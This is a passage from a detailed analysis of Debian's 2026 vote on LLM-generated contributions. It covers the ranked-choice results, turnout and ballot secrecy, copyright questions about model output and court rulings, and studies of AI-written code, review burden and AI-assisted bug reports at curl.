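### Results behind the headline

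Pogorelec's headline was that Debian developers "rejected an LLM ban". This is true of Option 1 but less true of Option 7, which would have disallowed LLM output in direct contributions. Voters ranked Option 7 above "None of the above" by 213 to 192, so Debian would have adopted that ban if those had been the only two choices and preferences had stayed the same.

The margin was small enough that eleven people changing their minds would have reversed it. Voters who ranked a proposal above "None of the above" also didn't necessarily like it. Some of the 213 may have wanted Debian to settle the question one way or another. Others may have thought little about where to rank "None of the above" because they expected one of the permissive proposals to win. But the result does show that Option 7 failed because voters preferred other proposals, whereas Option 1 failed because they preferred no resolution.

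Of the two bans, 230 voters preferred Option 7 and 95 preferred Option 1. Many of the 230 probably opposed both and chose the one they disliked less. Opponents of a ban had good reason to prefer Option 7, because it let people ask a model for advice and a later simple majority could have repealed it.

Reports of a vote in favour of AI understate the support for Option 6. It encourages contributors to avoid generative AI where practical, and 276 people ranked it above "None of the above", only five fewer than for Option 5. Most voters would apparently have accepted an official statement advising against the tools, provided that it left the choice to them. But voters preferred Option 5 to Option 6 by 210 to 130.

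Without Option 5 on the ballot, the same rankings would have made Option 2, which allowed LLM use on conditions, the winner. It beat Option 6, which discouraged LLM use, by 178 votes to 173, with 74 people ranking the two equally. If three of the 178 had ranked Option 6 above Option 2 instead, Option 6 would have led by 176 to 175. Since it also beat all the other remaining options, Debian's official position would then have been to discourage LLM use. Marc Haber's Option 5 beat both Option 2 and Option 6 by at least 55 votes.

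These reconstructions assume that people would have ranked the remaining options in the same order. With fewer proposals, the discussion and some people's votes would have been different, so the reconstructions are better evidence of the 425 voters' preferences in August than of what Debian would have done.

### First choices and percentages

When votes are counted by comparing options in pairs, an option can win even if very few voters rank it first. Among 100 voters, for example, 45 might want a ban, 45 full permission, and 10 a neutral statement. If both large groups rank the neutral statement second, it beats each of the other options by 55 to 45 and wins.

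Option 5 may have won partly in this way, since it was the only proposal that described itself as neither endorsing nor prohibiting the tools. The pairwise figures set an upper limit on how many voters ranked it alone in first place, though they don't give the exact number. Anyone who ranked it that way must have put it above Option 2, and only 203 of the 425 voters did, so Option 5 was not the sole first choice of most voters.

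By the same reasoning, at most 154 people had Option 8 as their sole first choice, at most 148 had Option 2, and at most 88 had Option 1. Within these limits, more people could have put Option 8 first than Option 5. Finding the actual numbers would require the tally sheet of individual ballots, which Debian's ballot statistics page links to.

The pairwise figures also don't show which preferences belonged to the same people, although they do imply a minimum overlap. Option 5 was ranked above "None of the above" by 281 voters, and Option 7 by 213. That totals 494, but only 425 people voted, so at least 69 must have done both. These voters preferred both the winning policy and a ban on LLM output to no resolution, which makes it hard to divide the membership neatly into supporters and opponents of AI.

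It is also hard to say exactly how many members lost. Probably about a third of the voters would have chosen a ban over the policy Debian adopted, since 139 preferred Option 7 to Option 5. The 154 who preferred Option 8 to the winner (36 per cent) are probably a less accurate estimate of that group. They fit one mailing-list participant's description of a "very large minority" against AI use fairly well, but they apparently included Hertzog, who wanted Debian to accept LLM contributions.

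A single percentage for Option 5's support can mislead. The 281 people who ranked it above "None of the above" were 66 per cent of those who voted, 69 per cent of those who expressed a preference between the two, and 27 per cent of all Developers. None of these is a share of the vote in the usual sense, and any figure presented as one is unreliable unless it comes from the individual ballots. Linuxiac avoided the problem by reporting the pairwise results.

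### Turnout and rejected ballots

About 41 per cent of the 1,045 Developers voted. In the election for Project Leader four months earlier, 347 of 1,039 had voted, or 33 per cent (Debian, 2026). That election is a weak comparison because members had little reason to vote unless they wanted to keep out the only candidate, Sruthi Chandran, who won by 289 to 50 (Debian, 2026).

Turnout in the fourteen leader elections from 2013 to 2026 was usually between 28 and 40 per cent. Only the 2021 election, with 45 per cent, drew a larger share of members than the vote on LLMs. In the Stallman vote, also held in spring 2021, 406 of the 1,018 Developers ranked the winning proposal above or below one of its rivals, so at least that many took part. Turnout in the LLM vote was therefore high by recent standards and similar to that in the Stallman vote, Debian's previous bitter dispute. It was well below the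 levels of the early 2000s, when more than half the members regularly voted for a leader.

The other 620 Developers had no ballot counted. Some may have been inactive, and others may have had no strong view or no time to read eight proposals. Counting them as for or against LLMs would be a mistake.

Debian received 575 ballots by email, according to its page of ballot statistics. The vote-counting program could not decode six of them. Another 70 failed the signature check, which confirms that a ballot was signed with a Developer's own cryptographic key. A further 61 had valid signatures, but the program could not read the form. That left 438 valid ballots from 425 people.

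The remaining 13 were repeat votes. Developers can vote again until voting closes, and only their latest ballot counts, as amacater (2020) explained in *Debian Project Leader Election 2020 Results*. Techzine's *Debian project will not ban the use of AI* reported nearly 450 valid votes, which is roughly the number of ballots but more than the number of people who voted.

Most of the 61 unreadable forms failed because they contained an invisible character, usually one that looks like an ordinary space but that the program doesn't handle correctly. The voter could have filled in the form correctly and had no way of seeing the problem.

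Debian rejected 137 ballots, or 24 per cent of those it received, compared with about 17 per cent in the 2026 leader election and about a third in the 2007 leader election. The number of people who lost their vote may be lower, because Debian sends a notice when it rejects a ballot, and people could correct the problem and try again. The published totals do not show how many did. The missing figure matters little for Option 5, which beat its nearest rival by 55 votes, but a few lost ballots could have changed the order of Options 2 and 6.

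### A secret ballot

Debian publishes the names of the people who voted, but not how each of them voted. This is fairly new for general resolutions. In 2021, leader elections were already secret but ballots on resolutions were not, and the Stallman vote made some members uneasy about that. The message *Secret ballot and RMS Resolution (2021)* argued that people might not vote freely after a debate in which participants had attacked one another through guilt by association. The present constitution, in force since March 2022, keeps secret who cast each ballot.

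Members can still check the result. Debian sends each voter a secret code in an encrypted email, and after the vote it publishes every ballot with a hash, a string of characters computed with that code. A voter can repeat the computation, find the ballot with the matching hash and confirm that Debian recorded it correctly. Anyone can recount the published ballots. However, voters can also use the code to prove to someone else how they voted. Public elections generally try to prevent this because it makes votes easier to buy or coerce.

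Hertzog welcomed the secret ballot because it let people vote for what they believed without fear. He had friends across the range of opinions, and hesitated twice before publishing his own ranking in case it damaged those friendships. He had been in Debian since 1998, and newer members probably had more reason to be cautious.

The result is consistent with Lucas Nussbaum's claim in February that many people would admit only in private to finding AI tools useful. Nearly twice as many people publicly seconded Option 8 as Nussbaum's Option 2, but Option 2 beat it by 229 to 162 in the secret vote. However, supporters of the permissive proposals had three texts to choose from, which may have split their seconds. The count suggests that the public lists of seconds reflected opinion poorly, but it is weaker evidence that fear was the reason.

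Because the vote was secret, outsiders also cannot look up how Pierre-Elliott Bécue and Andreas Tille ranked the conflicting texts they had helped put on the ballot.

### The corrected ballot and the titles

On 15 August, the day voting opened, the Secretary issued a corrected ballot with changes to the numbering and wording. *Debian General Resolution 2026/002* (2026), the comparison of the options on Debian's website, follows the corrected version. In a vote by email, a number beside the wrong proposal can make a voter's first choice their last. Anyone who had already voted could send a new ballot. Later ballots replaced only 13 valid ones during the two weeks of voting, so few people can have replaced a valid first-day vote because of the correction.

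Debian's vote page labels the proposals A to H as well as numbering them, and it gives Option 1 the title "No LLM contributions to Debian via Social Contract". According to Debian's published list of titles, the proposal's title on the ballot begins with "Ban" instead, which means the same but sounds harsher.

Some people also complained that the titles did not match the rules under them, and others that the titles were inconsistent. "Debian is created by humans" sounds like a general statement of values but is the title of a ban. "Climate destruction is a deal breaker" sounds like an absolute refusal, but its text only encourages people to avoid LLMs. Anyone who doesn't reject the tools altogether would find it hard to object to the title "Responsible Use of Generative AI".

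The titles varied because each proposer wrote their own and Debian has no editor to make them uniform. Uniform titles would have been hard to write, since the proposers disagreed even about whether to call the subject "AI" or "LLMs". Voters had the full texts and the discussion had lasted three weeks, so the titles probably misled few of those who followed it. They could have mattered more to someone who first opened the ballot on the last evening. Option 7, which had a mildly worded title, did much better than Option 1, but it also proposed a narrower ban and left the Social Contract unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from the count how much the title helped.

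## Whether Debian can accept work of uncertain copyright status

On Debian's vote page, Geiger argues that Debian refuses human work with unclear licensing and should not make an exception for LLM output.

Supporters of the permissive proposals think they need no exception, because contributors are already responsible for where their work came from, whatever tool they used, and Debian can correct mistakes under its existing rules. According to Brockmeier, Russ Allbery said in 2024 that if someone reported that AI-generated content infringed copyright, Debian would handle it like any other violation of the DFSG. Allbery thought the project should "plan to be reactive" and hoped that the law would be clearer before Debian had to decide a specific case.

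Both sides therefore agree that Debian must not distribute code without permission, but they disagree about whether using an LLM puts a file's copyright status in doubt before anyone has found a problem with it.

Both sides can cite how Debian treats human work. Debian would refuse an unlicensed picture taken from a website, because nobody has given permission to copy it. But when a contributor writes a patch and offers it under a free licence, Debian takes the contributor's word, and nobody searches existing software for a possible original. The permissive side wants Debian to treat LLM output the same way.

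A contributor's word about the origin of code is less reliable when the code comes from a model. Someone who copies a function from another program usually knows it, but someone who receives the same function from a model may not know it was copied. Charles Plessy had this in mind in 2024 when he called commercial AI systems "copyright laundering machines".

In the February debate, a participant answered that people copy unknowingly too. A programmer who replaces a slow sorting routine with quicksort has only a few ways to write it, and may half-remember a version from a textbook whose code is not free. This is a fair point about short, standard routines, but it is less convincing for long ones, because few people can reproduce a hundred lines from memory without noticing.

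The dispute involves three legal questions: whether anyone can own a language model's output, whether that output contains someone else's code, and whether the tool's terms of service restrict it. An unfavorable answer would affect a package very differently in each case.

### If nobody owns the output

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright protects AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expression. A person can meet this test by creatively modifying or arranging the output, but not by writing prompts, because "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" (report quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025).

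The Copyright Office tested this with an image generator. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, describes the resulting picture of a cat in its *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*. The prompt had not specified the cat's breed, pose or expression, or the human hand in the picture. The Office also rejected the argument that repeated prompting makes the output copyrightable. However, a larger human work does not lose its copyright because it includes some AI-generated material.

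The report guides the Office's decisions on registering works. It does not bind the courts, but their rulings have so far been consistent with it. In March 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that American copyright law requires a human author.

Suppose a packager has a model write a rules file, uploads it unchanged and offers it under the GNU General Public License (GPL). If the Copyright Office is right, the file has no copyright in the United States, so the GPL has no force there. Users can still copy, change and sell the file freely. Debian has long accepted software in the public domain, which has no copyright owner either.

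Debian would lose copyleft, the condition in licences like the GPL that anyone who distributes a modified version must pass on the same freedoms. A company could put the file into a closed product. This hardly matters for thirteen lines of build instructions. It would matter more if a model had written most of a program like lintian, whose authors chose a copyleft licence.

The copyright file would also be wrong, because it would name a copyright owner for work that has none. Correcting it would be difficult because Debian's standard layout reserves the label "public-domain" for works that are free of copyright in every country. The UK's copyright act of 1988 protects some computer-generated works and gives the rights to whoever made the necessary arrangements. The same work could therefore be protected in the UK but not in the US, in which case the label wouldn't apply.

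A contributor can avoid the problem by licensing whatever rights they may have. Under either country's law, Debian's users then have the freedoms that the DFSG require, so uncertainty about ownership is a weak reason for a ban.

### If the output contains someone else's code

Copied code is a more serious problem. In February, Nussbaum gave the example of asking a model for Python code that decompresses a gzip file without using any built-in compression library. Nussbaum thought the answer would probably contain unmodified existing code.

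A language model might output a function from a GPL program without the author's name or the licence, and a packager might add it to a Debian tool under a permissive licence that allows closed versions. Debian, its mirrors and systems such as Ubuntu would then distribute the function in breach of the GPL. A company that had relied on the copyright file to build a closed product on the tool would also be in breach.

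If the two licences were compatible, Debian could repair this by restoring the author's notice and correcting the licence stated for the tool. If they were incompatible, or if the function came from a proprietary program, someone would have to write a replacement and upload it to both unstable and stable. Copies that people had already downloaded would remain in use either way.

Nussbaum and Stefano Zacchiroli disagreed about who should look for such cases. Zacchiroli expected contributors to vet their tools once, because some coding assistants can compare their output with existing code. Debian could then fix whatever got through, as it does with other licence violations. Nussbaum replied that most assistants had no such feature, and preferred to rely on the contributor's judgement. Many prompts produce output that is trivial or so closely tied to the code around it that it could not have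 come from elsewhere. In Nussbaum's experience, a look at the proposed change is enough to tell whether to worry.

That is probably true of most packaging work. When Vila added a missing tool to hello's list of test dependencies, there was nothing to copy. But a contributor who looks at a change and thinks copying is likely still can't tell from it what the original was or what licence it had. Without a search tool, they can do little except discard the code.

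### How often models copy

In 2021, Albert Ziegler, who worked on Copilot at GitHub, measured how often it copied its training data in ordinary use. Ziegler took 453,780 suggestions of Python code that an early version of Copilot had made to GitHub's own staff, searched the training data for long matching passages, and sorted the matches by hand. After setting aside repeats and passages with an innocent explanation, Ziegler counted 41 cases of real copying, about one in 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks that a person used Copilot. Copilot tended to copy passages that already appeared in many projects, often when the file it was working on was nearly empty.

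LiCoEval, a later benchmark, was designed to find copying more readily. It gave 14 models the openings of functions from open-source projects and asked them to write the rest. An output counted as copied if it was too similar to the original for independent creation to be a plausible explanation. Among the best-performing models, between 0.88 and 2.01 per cent of outputs counted as copied. Most models also failed to give the correct licence, especially for copyleft code.

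The rates differ partly because LiCoEval prompted the models to complete specific existing functions, while GitHub's staff were doing their own work. Debian packaging is more like the GitHub staff's work, since a packager usually changes files that already have content, and it is less risky than writing a new tool from scratch.

Both studies predate the agents that packagers used in 2026, so neither gives a current rate. Even a very low rate would produce some copied code across tens of thousands of packages, but most of the contributions excluded by a ban on all LLM output would then contain no copied code. Someone who thinks Debian should tolerate no avoidable risk can accept these figures and still want a ban.

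### What the courts have decided

The ruling closest to Debian's situation came less than three weeks after the vote. Programmers who had published open-source code on GitHub sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot could reproduce their code without attribution. Their complaint included examples they called "essentially verbatim". They relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law, that forbids removing copyright notices and similar information from a work.

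On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the plaintiffs. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) wrote for the court that the tools do not remove notices from an existing copy but "create new works that never contained that information". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) described the suit as an attempt to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability. In *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) called the decision the first major appellate ruling on how AI coding tools can use open-source code.

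The ruling helps Debian less than these reactions suggest. By the time of the appeal, the complaint had no claim for copyright infringement, only the DMCA claim and two claims for breach of contract. The judges therefore did not decide whether distributing a copied function without permission infringes its author's copyright, so a packager who received the gzip function from Copilot could not cite this case as permission to ignore the GPL. The judges also declined to consider a second theory, about the tools' input, because the programmers had forfeited it.

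Courts elsewhere in the United States do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit. In December 2025, Judge Stein in New York declined to dismiss claims that AI output infringed copyright and that OpenAI had intentionally removed copyright notices, as *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) explains. At that stage a judge decides only whether the claims would be valid if the allegations were true.

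The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also matters for text other than code. Anthropic cited it a day later in its defence against a group of music publishers, according to *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) by PayAuthors, a site that tracks such lawsuits.

Rulings on whether training a model is lawful are a poor guide to the copyright status of its output. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. The authors who sued had not alleged that the model gave users copies of their books, and the judge noted that the case would have been different if they had. A company may thus train a model lawfully and still be responsible when the model reproduces a protected work.

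Thorsten Glaser drew a similar line between training and output under EU law. He argued in the February message that the copyright exception for text and data mining permits training for analysis, unless the owner has opted out, but does not cover using a model to produce new material. Such output would need an explicit licence or a model trained only on public-domain works.

A Munich court partly supported this in November 2025, in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. The court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised and could reproduce, and that the mining exception did not apply. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model which did not store copies of its training pictures was not itself an infringing copy. The two courts applied different laws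 to different kinds of model, so the decisions do not simply conflict.

Glaser's position goes much further than the Munich ruling. Glaser's draft *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025) treats generative AI output in general as derived from the training works. When a reader of Brockmeier's article described asking a model for documentation, rewriting it thoroughly and correcting its mistakes, Glaser replied that Debian should reject the result as still derivative. The Munich case was about lyrics that anyone could recognise, so it does not support the idea that a build file resembling no particular work belongs to everyone whose code was used in training.

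Debian's own liability is a separate matter. In *Cox v. Sony*, the US Supreme Court limited the responsibility of internet providers for what their customers copy. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026), the ruling requires proof of intent and protects code-hosting sites and package managers that do not check everything in advance. This is reassuring for Salsa, where users post their own code, but it may help less with the archive, because Debian itself chooses and publishes those packages.

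### If the tool's terms restrict the output

An AI provider's terms of service are a contract with its customer, and some providers' terms forbid using output to develop competing models. A packager who used such a service to write code for a free AI training program might break that contract, and the provider could close the account or sue.

The program's users never agreed to the terms, so the contract would not normally bind them. Their freedom would be at risk only if the company owned the output and licensed it restrictively. The package would then fail the DFSG, and Debian would have to replace the code or remove the package from main. This is unlikely in the United States, where the company would have as much trouble as the packager claiming copyright over purely machine-made text.

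This problem is also the easiest to avoid, since a contributor can read the terms once and choose another tool. Running a freely licensed model locally removes it completely. After the vote, a participant quoted by Slashdot wanted Debian to treat local models separately, because people could control their training data much better. That is true only of models whose makers publish the data. A downloaded model with undisclosed training data can reproduce a GPL function just as a hosted one can.

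### Prompts as source code

In the February debate, Bdale Garbee, who later seconded Option 5, asked what the preferred form is for modifying code that someone made by typing prompts. The phrase comes from the GPL, which defines a work's source code as the preferred form for modifying it. The DFSG require programs to come with their source, so the answer could determine what a package has to include. Nussbaum answered that the preferred form would be the input to the tool, not the code it produced.

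Wouter Verhelst pointed out in 2025 that Debian already has a very wide idea of source code, which includes the layered files of the image editor GIMP. Someone who wants to move a caption in a picture needs the layered file, because the exported picture merges the caption with the background. In Nussbaum's answer, the prompt is like the layered file and the code is like the exported picture.

The comparison fails when someone has to fix a bug. LWN commenter gf2p8affineqb (2026) observed in *Preferred form of modification* that changing the input of an ordinary programming tool has a predictable, local effect, whereas nobody can predict how an LLM's output will respond to a changed prompt. Another commenter, geofft (2026), noted in *Preferred form of modification* that people can run LLMs so that the same input always gives the same output. That would let Debian reproduce a file exactly, but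 it would not help a maintainer who wants to correct one line without changing the rest. Providers also withdraw old models, after which a saved prompt no longer produces the same code.

Nussbaum's answer would also create a problem for Nussbaum's own proposal. If prompts were the source, Debian would need both the prompts and the model to rebuild the code. Because most packagers use proprietary models, nearly all LLM-written code would then be unfit for main. Contributors are not asked to keep their prompts under Option 2 or Option 5.

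A better test is what maintainers edit. If they change a line in the rules file, the rules file is the source, even if a model wrote it. If a project kept a detailed specification, had a model regenerate the whole program whenever the specification changed, and never edited the code, the specification could reasonably be called the source. Packaging was rarely done that way in 2026, but it could become more common as models improve.

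### Whether Debian can go on without a position

Pogorelec pointed out that the result is awkward because Debian requires a licence for everything in its archive but has declined to decide how that requirement applies to model output.

The two can coexist for now, because a copyright file records the terms on which people have offered their work and has never guaranteed that a court would agree. A packager can license whatever rights exist in a model-written patch under the GPL, and Debian doesn't have to settle who owns it first. If someone later finds a copied function, Debian can remove it under its existing rules, as Allbery suggested.

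The weak point in Option 5 is its requirement that contributors avoid content whose legal status they "cannot reasonably justify". Read strictly, this could exclude any long piece of LLM output, since its user cannot trace it to a source, but it could also mean only that the contributor must have no particular reason for suspicion. Haber's text does not specify which reading applies. The team that reviews new packages will probably have to decide, because it has promised to cite a rule for every rejection, and two reviewers could reasonably treat the same package differently.

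Most of the rulings people are waiting for would not force Debian to vote again. If a higher court confirmed that machine-written code has no owner, Debian would need better wording for its copyright files. A ruling that copied output infringes copyright would confirm what contributors should already assume. A large award of damages against a distributor would put more pressure on Debian, particularly because contributors do not have to mark LLM work, so nobody could list the files to check.

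A court ruling would force a decision if it adopted Glaser's theory and treated a model's output as derived from its training data even when the output resembles no particular work. Contributors could then no longer truthfully state a licence for LLM-written code, because the code would be subject to conditions set by countless unknown authors. Debian would find it hard to ignore such a ruling from the US Supreme Court or the EU's Court of Justice. But the ruling would cover upstream code too, so even Geiger's ban would not solve the problem.

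## Whether AI help improves the work or burdens reviewers and newcomers

Besides copyright, the concerns behind Matthias Geiger's proposed ban include quality and community, which depend on each other. If models write unreliable packaging, reviewers have to catch the mistakes. If that work wears them out, Debian needs newcomers who can take over, and Geiger doubts that people who rely on an LLM learn enough to do so.

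Supporters of LLM use answer that current models rarely make the mistakes Geiger describes, that Debian's reviewers already reject bad work, and that a ban would itself discourage newcomers. Better models would settle only the dispute over quality, not the one over the burden on reviewers and newcomers.

### Mistakes in packaging

On quality, Geiger argues that a model mixes packaging conventions from different years because it has learned from all of them. On Debian's vote page, Geiger warns of broken watch files, invented copyright entries and "overrides out of context". An override makes the package checker lintian ignore a particular warning, so in the wrong package it can hide a real fault.

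The mechanism is plausible, but Geiger's evidence for it is general, and none of the three citations on accuracy tests language models on packaging. They are a November 2023 article about chatbots that make things up, a 2025 study of a model's internal workings, and a news report of a remark by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman.

Mahinovs thinks these problems disappeared from practical work at least a year before the vote. Much of the change probably came from agents, which can test a package and fix what fails before a person looks at it. Under the winning policy, contributors are also expected to test the output themselves.

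Tests miss some errors, such as a wrong copyright file, and Geiger writes that a beginner with a faulty draft "would not know how to fix it". A duty to test helps least when contributors can't tell a good result from a bad one, so the disagreement is partly about who will be using the tools.

Research on AI-written code in general is mixed. Pogorelec cites the security company OX Security, which analysed more than 300 code repositories, 50 of them using AI coding tools, and found that the models' code was no worse, line for line, than people's, but that its volume was a problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies. In one, open-source projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor worked faster for a while, but their code grew more complex. In another, a controlled experiment, programmers had to extend code that others had written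 with AI help, and found it no harder to maintain. The experiment is more relevant to Debian because packages often pass from one maintainer to another, but none of this research is about packaging.

### A company that doubled its output

The main study by He and colleagues followed a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within twelve months. The measure of output was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it enters the shared code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

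Output per active developer doubled. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI tools, relative to colleagues whose use had not changed. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started and kept rising with use, reaching roughly one and a half times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the researchers could not tell how much of it AI had caused. Developers also chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

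The share of changes that undid an earlier change did not go up, and developers did not follow an AI-written change with a bug fix more often than with a new feature. These measures would have revealed a sudden collapse in quality, but not a mistake that nobody had noticed yet or code that will be hard to change in five years.

The company paid for the extra output in review:

| Approximate figures | Early in the study | By the end |
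|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Typical size of a pull request, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many. Reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developers.

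This weakens the reply that review already filters out bad work. At this company, review changed as the volume of work grew, and automated reviewers took over part of it. If quality held up, that may be because the automated reviewers were good, because the original code was good, or because the damage takes longer than a few months to show.

### From a company to volunteers

Debian should probably expect a smaller gain in output. He and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound, because the company was keen on AI and did not limit what its engineers spent on it. By April 2026, spending on Claude Code alone had reached $856 a month per developer who submitted changes, up from $42 the previous July. Few volunteers would pay that themselves. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but by 12 per cent in older ones, which was too little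 to distinguish from no effect. Much of Debian's packaging dates from well before 2022.

The strain on reviewers could carry over to Debian more fully, because a company can assign people to review or pay for automated review, whereas Debian depends on volunteers. Debian Developers' routine updates need no approval, so the pressure would fall on sponsors, the team that checks new packages, and maintainers who receive patches and bug reports.

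Geiger writes that Debian has "a shrinking number of human volunteers" to do such reviewing. But Debian's membership grew slightly between 2021 and 2026. That count includes inactive members and leaves out the many contributors who are not Developers, so the number of people willing to sponsor a stranger's package could still have fallen.

### Why more code does not mean as much more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-hosting site. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, before the tools were so widely used. Completion tools raised the number of commits, or recorded changes, by 40 per cent. The total increase was 140 per cent with agents working alongside the programmer and 180 per cent with agents working on their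 own. But the number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and releases by 30 per cent.

Comparing 180 with 30 per cent is a little unfair. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for the most independent agents, because those agents cannot publish releases directly. Without them, the comparison is between 140 and 30 per cent, which is still a large drop.

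Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which the product of each stage needs human effort at the next. A simplified version for a single stage is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *X* is the code that arrives, *H* is the human effort spent on checking and finishing it, and *Y* is what comes out. The exponent follows from the paper's estimate of how poorly one substitutes for the other (an elasticity of 0.25), while the equal weights are only for illustration. Suppose *X* and *H* both start at 1. Doubling the code then raises the output by 21 per cent, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 per cent, unless people put in more effort too.

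Packagers do much of their work after upstream developers have written the program, so a tool that only speeds up coding would help them less than it helps those developers. An agent that also builds the package and works through the errors should help packagers more, because it takes over some of the effort that *H* stands for.

In the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, new applications became more common, but their total use during their first three months did not increase. This hardly affects repairs to existing packages, but it matters more for the queue of new ones, because Debian's reviewers could spend their time on programs that very few people want.

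People in these arguments often cite a trial of early 2025 tools, in which Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein found that experienced open-source developers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI. That finding is now out of date. Short studies may miss the gains that come with practice, according to He and colleagues, who note that the slowdown occurred in mature code, where their own company also gained least. The weaker results in mature code are still a reason for packagers to keep their expectations modest.

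### Who reads AI-written changes in open source

Open-source projects merge many AI-written changes without a second person reading them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) compared pull requests by AI and by people in the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. People often took part by steering the agent rather than judging the code themselves.

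*On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar result for changes that a person and an AI tool made together. Most of these changes closed without an explicit review. About two thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing, and those passed faster and with less scrutiny than core members' changes. The pattern was reversed for changes people made without AI, with outsiders waiting longer.

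The difference is smaller in a study of larger projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave every contributor equal weight, so a few prolific people probably account for it.

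When people do review AI-written code, it may take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes did not go through more rounds, but reviewers wrote about 9 per cent more comments on them.

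An unreviewed change can still be good. Many GitHub projects have a single active owner, who merges their own work much as a Debian Developer uploads a routine update. But the figures weaken the assurance that existing review will catch LLMs' mistakes, because review can catch them only if someone does it.

Even compulsory review, one of the remedies Simon Richter discussed in March, might not be thorough. Richter foresaw that people might "start forming circles of mutual approval". Something similar happened at the software company without any collusion, when busy reviewers approved twice as many changes without comment.

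### Bug reports at curl

The best-documented case of AI-written bug reports is curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent 2025 complaining about reports of security holes that did not exist. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk from October, he showed a report whose faulty function, crash and debugging session were all made up. The project stopped paying rewards for genuine finds on 1 February 2026.

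The fake reports then largely stopped, but the total kept rising. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by April curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double the earlier rate. About 15 or 16 per cent described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI, and many of the others described an ordinary bug. Developers of Firefox, Git, the Linux kernel, Python and many other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

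AI-assisted security reports to curl are now mostly accurate rather than invented. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) therefore rejects the advice in its title, because ignoring a real vulnerability would leave users exposed. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the preceding months involved AI to some extent. They often included a good demonstration of the fault, which used to be the hardest part of reporting one. But they were also hundreds of lines long and did not distinguish well between vulnerabilities and harmless bugs.

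Accurate reports can take more work than false ones. Someone has to understand each report and decide how serious it is, which Stenberg estimates takes hours or days, although the repair is usually quick. In mid-October about ten arrived every day. From 26 October the curl project required people to post minor security problems in public, where anyone could help with them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) gives overload as the only reason for the change and describes the maintainers as "brought to the brink of what we can muster".

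The pace of reports varied after that. On 5 November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic rated 44 of the 45 as low in severity. Only eight new reports came in during the week to 21 November, and none was a vulnerability.

Curl's experience supports Gard Spreemann's argument from asymmetry better than Geiger's argument about quality, because the burden grew while the reports improved. It also shows a gap in the winning policy, which asks people to seek consensus before filing bugs in bulk. Most of curl's reports came from separate people who each sent a few, so that request would not have applied to them, even though several sometimes found the same fault with the same tools.

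The surge in bug reports may be temporary. A commenter on Stenberg's April article, who works on the web traffic software HAProxy, thought projects were clearing a backlog of old bugs, some more than ten years old, and would have fewer emergencies afterwards. For now, Debian's maintainers have to pass the resulting fixes on to users of the stable release, whatever Debian decides about its own use of LLMs.

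### Learning to maintain a package

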